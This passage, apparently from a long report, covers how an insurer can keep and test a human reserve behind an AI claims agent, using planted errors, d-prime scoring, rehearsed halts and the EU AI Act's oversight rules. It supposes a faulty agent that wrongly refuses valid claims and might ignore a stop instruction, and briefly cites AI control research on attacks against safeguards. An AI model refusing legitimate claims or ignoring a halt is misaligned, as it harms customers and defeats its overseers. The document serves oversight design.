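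All three distributors were still running "under constrained operations" when CISA's alert came out about two months later. An organisation should expect its manual operation to be worse than its automated one for some time, and decide beforehand which services it will allow to get worse.

CISA also advises organisations to rehearse plans for operating or shutting down safely, and to assume in those plans that the control system is actively working against them. This assumption is useful even though few insurers will face a hostile claims agent, because it exposes hidden dependencies. For example, an insurer may find that it can stop the agent only by sending it an instruction, which a faulty agent might ignore. Cutting off the agent's access to the payment system would stop its payments even if it ignored instructions. Staff should also be able to reach the list of open claims, customers'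 telephone numbers and settlement forms when the agent's software is down.

### Going back after months or years

The Ukrainian operators returned to a way of working that still existed. After three years of using its agent, the insurer may have lost the staff and much else that its old way of working relied on.

Suppliers move on when an insurer stops giving them work. If the agent assesses all damage from photographs, the independent loss adjusters who visit homes and estimate repairs will find other clients. An outside claims-handling firm will not keep 50 people free for an insurer that has let its contract lapse.

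Changes to records are harder to notice. The agent may store its reasons in a form that only it can search, and a software upgrade may remove the old claims screens. The manual still describes the products of three years ago because nobody has needed to update it.

Informal know-how is the hardest to inventory because most of it was never written down. It includes which garages pad their estimates, which kinds of letter make customers give up, and whom to ring at the bank when a payment gets stuck. Each item is small, but together they probably account for much of the difference between settling 14 claims a day and settling five.

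The insurer can keep most of the suppliers and records cheaply by using them now and then. Regular days without the agent would also show whether the forms still match the policies and whether anyone still has a login for the payment system.

Some firms have returned to relying more on people after automating customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again, while keeping the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. It withdrew the cuts and apologised the next month, after the staff union argued that call volumes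 were rising.

Both firms reversed under favourable conditions. The bank changed its mind within weeks, and Klarna needed people for work that many job-seekers can learn fairly quickly. Their managers were also responding to poor service or heavy demand, which they could see, rather than to a hidden flaw. The cases show that firms can sometimes reverse cuts, but they are weak evidence that an insurer could replace experienced claims handlers years after the last ones left. Failed attempts to go back may also be missing from the record, since firms would have little reason to announce them.

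A theoretical result from July 2026 appears to point the other way. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that gives each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost after an adjustment for risk. Let *C* be the cost of using a person, *R* the risk that the person brings and λ the weight that the firm puts on risk, with *C*′ and *R*′ for the AI system. The firm uses the AI when

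$$C' + \lambda R' < C + \lambda R.$$

They then prove that the firm never goes back to the person if four conditions hold:

- The AI is strictly cheaper at some moment, after the adjustment for risk.
- The AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises after that.
- The person's risk-adjusted cost and the organisation's constraints, such as legal requirements, stay the same.
- Switching costs nothing worth counting.

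The proof assumes that the AI is cheaper today, that its cost never rises and that the alternative's cost never falls, so the AI stays cheaper. Banerjee and Singh accept that the irreversibility "is not absolute" and list changes that could undo it, including better human skills, higher AI risk and new regulation.

A new kind of failure breaks the second condition. Suppose the agent costs €2 a claim and the insurer adds €3 for its risk, while a claims handler costs €12 and adds €1 for risk. The agent's total is lower, at €5 against €13. When the insurer discovers the burst-pipe refusals, it raises the amount for the agent's risk to €15, which brings the agent's total to €17 and makes the handler the cheaper option. In the model, the firm goes back to people immediately, because switching is free and skilled handlers are still available at the old price.

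A real insurer would have to rebuild its claims department first. If that added €5 to each claim, the handler would cost €18, and the insurer would keep an agent that it now knows to be flawed. Banerjee and Singh include significant switching costs among the changes that could bring people back, but a cost of returning would normally make a return less likely. The firm in their theorem never goes back because it never wants to, whereas the human reserve is for an organisation that wants to go back and may be unable to. The theorem therefore does not count against keeping a reserve, which holds down the €5 cost of rebuilding.

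The model is more useful for understanding how the loss happens. Because its costs add up linearly, the best choice jumps from all human to all AI at a single threshold. Banerjee and Singh note that other cost functions could give a smoother change. If real firms behave roughly like this, an insurer could lose its practising staff, suppliers and manual procedures in a single reorganisation, with little time to find out which of them it needed.

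### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers two of the three powers. As Gaube and colleagues explain, its Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

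Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not the settlement of household or motor claims, so the insurer's agent would probably fall outside these duties.

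Even where Articles 14 and 26 apply, they do not require everything a reserve needs. In Article 14, the word "reverse" refers to a single output. Neither article requires an organisation to keep another way of doing the work, so a deployer could press the stop button correctly and have nothing to switch to. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but does not say how they should stay competent. Unlike the rules for American reactor operators, it sets no minimum amount of recent unaided work and no regular test. A deployer could appoint experienced claims handlers in 2027 and still list them as competent in 2032, even if they had settled no claims themselves in those five years.

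The model by Banerjee and Singh suggests that a cost-minimising firm will do only what such a rule requires. If the law requires people to do some share of the work, and the AI is strictly cheaper, the firm gives people exactly that share. The same logic would apply to skill. If the law requires only that a competent person hold the post, and nobody checks competence after the appointment, the cheapest way to comply is to keep someone in the post without paying to maintain their skill.

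## Testing the reserve before it is needed

An auditor who suspects that the insurer's reviewers are less competent than their records suggest can check the documents or test the reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range between these two approaches. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether overseers have been trained on the system's limits. At the other, overseers watch the system for a set time while researchers record whether they spot bad outputs and step in correctly. A checklist is cheap but may certify oversight that does not work, while a test takes expertise and money, and its results may not apply in other settings.

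Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first, then testing where it leaves doubt. That order is risky for a human reserve, because a reviewer who last settled a claim five years ago could pass both items on the checklist.

### A procedure in six steps

The insurer could test its reserve like this, writing down the pass marks before it starts:

1. Name the failure. "Reviewers must notice wrongly closed duplicates within a week, using the claim files and the agent's log" is a claim that somebody can test. "Reviewers ensure quality" isn't.
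2. Remove the checker. Reviewers work without the agent's decision, its summary and any automatic warnings.
3. Use unseen cases with seeded errors, which are known errors planted among real cases. Someone else must have settled the right answers beforehand.
4. Record false alarms as well as misses.
5. Time the response, from the first planted error to the moment the agent stops.
6. Rehearse a halt and a day of fallback operation.

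Most of the early steps come from Gan and Gan, who add two warnings. A checker may stop working because the claims have changed, so the test should include unfamiliar ones, such as repairs to bumpers with sensors. Reviewers tested without one tool may still rely on others. If they and a backup program use the same out-of-date price guide, they will make the same mistakes.

### Measuring detection with d′

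A reviewer who flags every claim catches every error, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). Imagine that each claim gives a reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, and that the reviewer flags any claim above some threshold. Sound claims produce impressions scattered in a bell curve, and bad claims produce a second bell curve further up the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

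$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

Here *z* of a share is the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, −1.645 for 5% and 1.282 for 90%. A reviewer who flags half of all claims at random has detection and false-alarm rates that are both 50%, so d′ is 0.

Gan and Gan work through an example with the middle of the three organisations in their simulation.

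| Situation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| The same people without it | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| The same people without it, flagging more | 78.9% | 20% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| A target of 90% without the checker | 90.0% | 5% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

In the last column, the sources of evidence in their model add together, so the checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25. The remaining 2.71 is made up of 0.25 from untrained evidence and 2.46 from trained skill. To reach the 90% target without the checker, the organisation would need trained skill of 8.56 − 0.25 = 8.31, about 3.4 times what it has.

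Reviewers who lower their threshold flag more claims without getting better at telling good from bad, so d′ stays the same. Detection still rises from 50.0% to 78.9%, and the trained skill needed for the 90% target falls from 8.31 to 4.26. The pass mark should therefore fix a false-alarm rate. Otherwise, two teams with the same skill could report detection rates nearly 30 points apart.

The same cases can also test the checker and how people use it. A checker worth 6.25 has a d′ of 2.5 and would catch about 80% of errors on its own, at 5% false alarms. If reviewers working with it also caught 80%, instead of the expected 91.1%, they would be adding nothing. They might be deferring to the checker or noticing only the errors it already flags. If the checker's own score falls when Gan and Gan's test is repeated on recent claims, it has probably become worse at checking current work, even if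 nobody has reported a fault.

The formula assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. Reviewers can help check this by grading each claim from "certainly sound" to "certainly wrong" instead of only deciding whether to flag it, which gives a value of d′ at several thresholds. If those values rise or fall steadily across the thresholds, the insurer needs an index other than d′.

### What 200 claims can show

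Suppose the insurer tests its team with 100 bad decisions and 100 good ones. At half an hour each, the reviews take 100 staff hours, or two days of the time the insurer sets aside for review. Gan and Gan calculate that a test of this size estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 when the team's true rates are 50% of errors caught and 5% false alarms. A team that scored 50% might therefore really catch anywhere from about 31% to 69% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

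Most of the uncertainty comes from the good cases, because only about five of the 100 will produce a false alarm. With 400 good cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

The smaller test can distinguish the team in the example from one that meets the 90% target, but it can't detect slow decay. In the simulation, trained skill shrinks by about 0.37 in a period without practice, while the standard error of d′² is about 0.8. By a rough calculation, two tests would each need about 75 times as many cases to have a good chance of detecting that loss. Gan and Gan recommend longer intervals between tests, more cases, or pooling results across people. They also note that noisy scores make skill seem to fade faster than it does. The insurer can correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately.

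A test in which half the decisions are wrong will also overstate reviewers' skill, because reviewers, like the radiologists reading mammograms, find more errors when errors are common. The insurer could avoid this by hiding one altered decision each day among the 80 claims that reviewers read in depth daily. After 100 working days it would have 100 planted errors, plus about 7,900 ordinary claims for measuring false alarms, provided that someone checks the claims that reviewers flag. The standard error of d′ would be about 0.13, half that of the two-day test, but the test would take five months. It makes sense to use the short test before the agent takes over and after large changes, and to run the slow one all year.

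### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors in daily work for years. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. This gives officers frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. A European Union rule requires officers who fall below a minimum score to take extra training and pass a test on X-ray images before they return to screening.

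Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images. Earlier studies had reported about 80% and 90%. When 51 professional officers rated 600 images from that airport, they judged 34% unrealistic because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, floated at an odd angle, or lay where no attacker would put it.

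Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well officers would detect real threats. They still consider the method useful, partly because officers who do well on planted images also do well on a separate certification test. That agreement is a good reason to trust the ranking of officers more than the 88% figure. The scores also leave out false alarms, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

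Officers judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it put the threat inside a bag. Invented claims would have a similar problem at the insurer, because reviewers would soon learn to recognise the test team's typing or its made-up garages. It would be better to take a genuine claim that the agent settled correctly and show reviewers an altered decision, while the customer gets the correct one. Before using a batch, the test team could ask two experienced handlers to pick out the altered decisions by their appearance alone, and discard the batch if they succeed.

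### Rehearsing the halt

Software companies practise for failures by causing them, a method called chaos engineering. Engineers break part of a running system, for instance by shutting down a server, and watch whether the rest keeps working. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review, explains that these controlled failures reveal weaknesses in a company's monitoring, in how alerts reach the right people or in the switch to backup systems. The teams then meet to discuss what went wrong.

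Tests can easily leave out the people who must respond to a failure. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), which reviewed 50 articles and other sources by practitioners and checked its findings in workshops with the chipmaker NXP, reports that many testing efforts concentrate on the technology and overlook the organisation. Companies are therefore turning to "game days", on which staff must deal with a simulated failure as if it were real. Support for game days comes largely from practitioners' own accounts, which are weak evidence that the exercises shorten real outages. The case for using them to find practical faults, such as a wrong telephone number, is stronger.

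The insurer's game day could start with a story that no single person can see. The test team alters five duplicate closures from one building, gives the complaints staff two angry letters, and tells the finance team that spending on home claims has dipped. An observer writes down when each of these things happens:

- a reviewer first doubts a closure
- the doubts reach the shared list of unexplained incidents
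- the named person or a reviewer orders a halt
- the agent stops in the phone app, the call centre and the broker's website
- a person settles the first claim by hand.

The gaps between these times show where to spend money. If the reviewers had doubts on Monday morning and nobody ordered a halt until Wednesday, more practice at reading files would not help. At least one game day should fall on a weekend, and the staff should not know the date in advance.

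The insurer can test its fallback by running it for a full day in one small region. The earlier plans assumed that 20 reviewers would settle 280 claims a day. They might settle only 180, because the old forms no longer match the policies and only four people can log in to the payment system. At that rate, if the insurer halted the whole agent and people had to handle 1,000 files a day, it would need about 90 extra handlers instead of 50, and its contract with the outside firm would be too small. The insurer can also test that contract by asking the firm to send ten people the next morning.

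Complete rehearsals also give some evidence about *r*, the probability that the whole reserve works when needed. The reserve beats dismissing the reviewers only if *r* is above one third. If *r* were exactly one third, the insurer would have a 1 in 27 chance of passing three independent rehearsals in a row. Three passes are therefore fairly good evidence that the reserve is worth having, if the rehearsals were about as hard as a real failure. One failure is weaker evidence against it, since a reserve with an *r* of 0.7 would fail at least one of three rehearsals about two thirds of the time.

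### Errors nobody thought to plant

Planted errors can test only for failures that someone has already thought of. Gan and Gan state that seeded cases measure detection of the seeded kinds only, and that their framework does not establish protection against unknown kinds of failure. This limits everything above, because the case for a human reserve depends on novel failures. A team that finds 90% of forged invoices has shown that it can find forged invoices, and probably that its members read the files and understand the policies. They would need to do both to notice anything new, but no one has measured how well finding planted errors predicts finding new kinds. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, people got better only at finding the letter that the researchers planted more often, which is a reason not to expect much.

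The insurer can narrow the gap by having outsiders design some of the errors. Retired claims handlers, a garage owner or a rival insurer's auditor would think of different mistakes from the people who built the monitors. The designers should not tell the reviewers or the engineers what kind of error is coming, and the insurer should ask reviewers only whether a decision is sound. It should also score the first time reviewers see each kind of error separately, since the second time tests memory.

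A tougher test comes from AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm. Researchers in that field already invent attacks to test their safeguards. Gan and Gan propose scoring human auditors on whether they catch those attacks. Earlier work had assumed that an audit always uncovers a successful attack.

In these tests, the number of kinds of error matters more than the number of examples. Suppose outsiders design ten new kinds of error and the reviewers notice six of them. The best estimate is that they would notice 60% of such kinds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Planting another hundred examples of the same ten kinds would hardly narrow the interval. Even 50 kinds would represent only errors that outsiders can imagine, so the insurer should also track unexpected faults in the agent. For each one, it can record who noticed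 first and how many customers the fault had harmed by then. If customers always report these faults before the reviewers suspect them, the planted errors have been too easy.

### Signs that review is nominal

Between tests, managers can look for signs in the ordinary records. Each one can mislead.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any rejections | A careful reader would find some errors | The agent may make very few, and a reviewer can reject at random to look careful |
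| Seconds per case | Nobody can read a claim file in 1.2 seconds | Some claims are obvious, and a file can stay open through lunch |
| The same written reason on every case | The reviewer may be pasting it in | Many claims are alike, and an AI assistant can write varied reasons |
| Source documents never opened | The reviewer relies on the agent's summary | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
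| No halt in several years | People may be afraid to order one | Nothing may have gone wrong |

Outsiders judge human review mainly by how often reviewers reject the AI's decisions. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that regulators take rare overrides as a sign that a decision is really automated, and explains why the counts mislead. The number of rejections to expect depends on how often the system is wrong. If the insurer's agent gets 5% of claims wrong, a reviewer who reads 300 claims a month and catches half of the errors should reject seven or eight, and a month with no rejections would be very unlikely. If the agent gets only one claim in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer would reject nothing in about six months out of seven. A high count doesn't prove that review is good either, because people often overrule AI systems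 that are right.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to write a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Writing a reason may usefully slow a reviewer down. But a small audit may not detect rubber-stamping. With an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, 60 approved claims would contain about three errors if the reviewer caught nothing and one or two if the reviewer caught half. By a rough calculation, the auditor would have to reread about 400 claims to tell the two reviewers apart.

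Planted errors are a much easier way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes, because a few are enough. A reviewer who catches half of them would miss five in a row only once in 32 tries. Planted errors are also harder to game. Reviewers who know that managers track their time per case can leave files open to seem thorough, but the only reliable way to find a planted error is to look for errors. The time records are best used to decide whom to test first.

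### After a failed test

The insurer's response should depend on which part failed. If reviewers missed the errors, practice is the obvious remedy unless the skill gap is too large to close. The team in Gan and Gan's example would need 3.4 times its trained skill to catch 90% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate. If the insurer could accept a 20% rate while the checker was down, the team would need 1.7 times its trained skill, which it might reach after a year of unaided work on difficult files. The retest after training should use new cases.

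A second checker could fill the gap instead. It would have to contribute 8.31 − 2.46 = 5.85, which means catching about 78% of errors by itself with a 5% false alarm rate. It would also have to make different mistakes from the reviewers and keep working if the first checker stops. An insurer that buys both checkers from the same vendor should test whether they fail together.

The insurer might also give the agent less to do. If reviewers can judge windscreen claims but not burst-pipe claims, people could take the burst-pipe claims back from the agent until the team passes the test. This works only for small categories, because people settle so few claims a day. If nobody can check a larger category, the insurer can only suspend the agent there or delay its decisions until somebody qualified can look at them. Gan and Gan list delay, suspension and outside expertise as alternatives to a human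 reserve, and accept that an organisation with such protection may need little or no reserve.

Finally, the insurer can admit that it has no human reserve. In the earlier example, a reserve that existed only on paper left the insurer 4 million worse off than it would have been without one. An insurer that admits the gap can save that money, cap the amount the agent may refuse without a second opinion, or tell its regulator what protection it does have.

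### Green's rule that evidence comes first

Green thinks government agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. In his view, requirements for such oversight let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm that algorithms do. Crootof and colleagues call a similar mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old way of dividing work between what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person and assume that the person will make up for the algorithm's weaknesses.

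Green's remedy has two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence, such as experiments. The public then reviews the justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only with approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the people the algorithm may harm.

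Later work has taken up the demand for evidence but has not settled what the evidence should show. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats reducing risk as the central aim and proposes that overseers are effective when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. That describes a good overseer, but a reviewer could meet the definition and still miss the burst-pipe refusals. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over from a failing system, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the person or the system would alone. The insurer's reserve needs the first two, and an experiment showing better average results on ordinary claims would not be evidence that reviewers can do either.

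The problems with testing that Langer and colleagues raise also apply to Green's rule. A test shows little where people disagree about the right answer, as they do about fairness, and small firms may not be able to afford one. Testing is easier for the insurer because its policies give an answer for most claims, and 200 test files took 100 staff hours. A small charity that uses AI to rank grant applications has neither advantage. But dropping the demand for evidence is also risky because, as Langer and colleagues warn, almost any arrangement can pass as compliant without testable standards, and auditors may accept a justification invented afterwards.

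Another possible objection is that Green's rule delays useful systems while mistakes continue under existing practices. That is a fair objection to demanding perfection, but the rule as Green states it requires only evidence about the oversight an agency proposes. If a system were accurate enough on its own, the agency could presumably argue for it on that basis, without claiming that reviewers make it safe.

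Timing is a more serious problem, because a team tested before adoption is fresh from manual work and will score better than it would later. Any approval based on that test should therefore expire. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to retest, but mention updates to the AI system and changes of staff as possible triggers. The insurer could retest after every major update and at least once a year, since 15% of its team changes annually.

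No experiment can satisfy the rule for failures that nobody has imagined, so a strict reading would stop an agency from ever citing human review as protection against them. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, suggests a workable compromise. The company either measures the success rate of human review or openly states the rate it assumes, and the whole arrangement is then tested on cases set aside for that purpose. The insurer could report that its reviewers caught 50 of 100 planted errors in March, that they noticed six of the ten kinds of error designed by outsiders, and that it assumes a 40% chance of noticing a failure unlike any of these. A regulator who thinks 40% is too high can then challenge that assumption.
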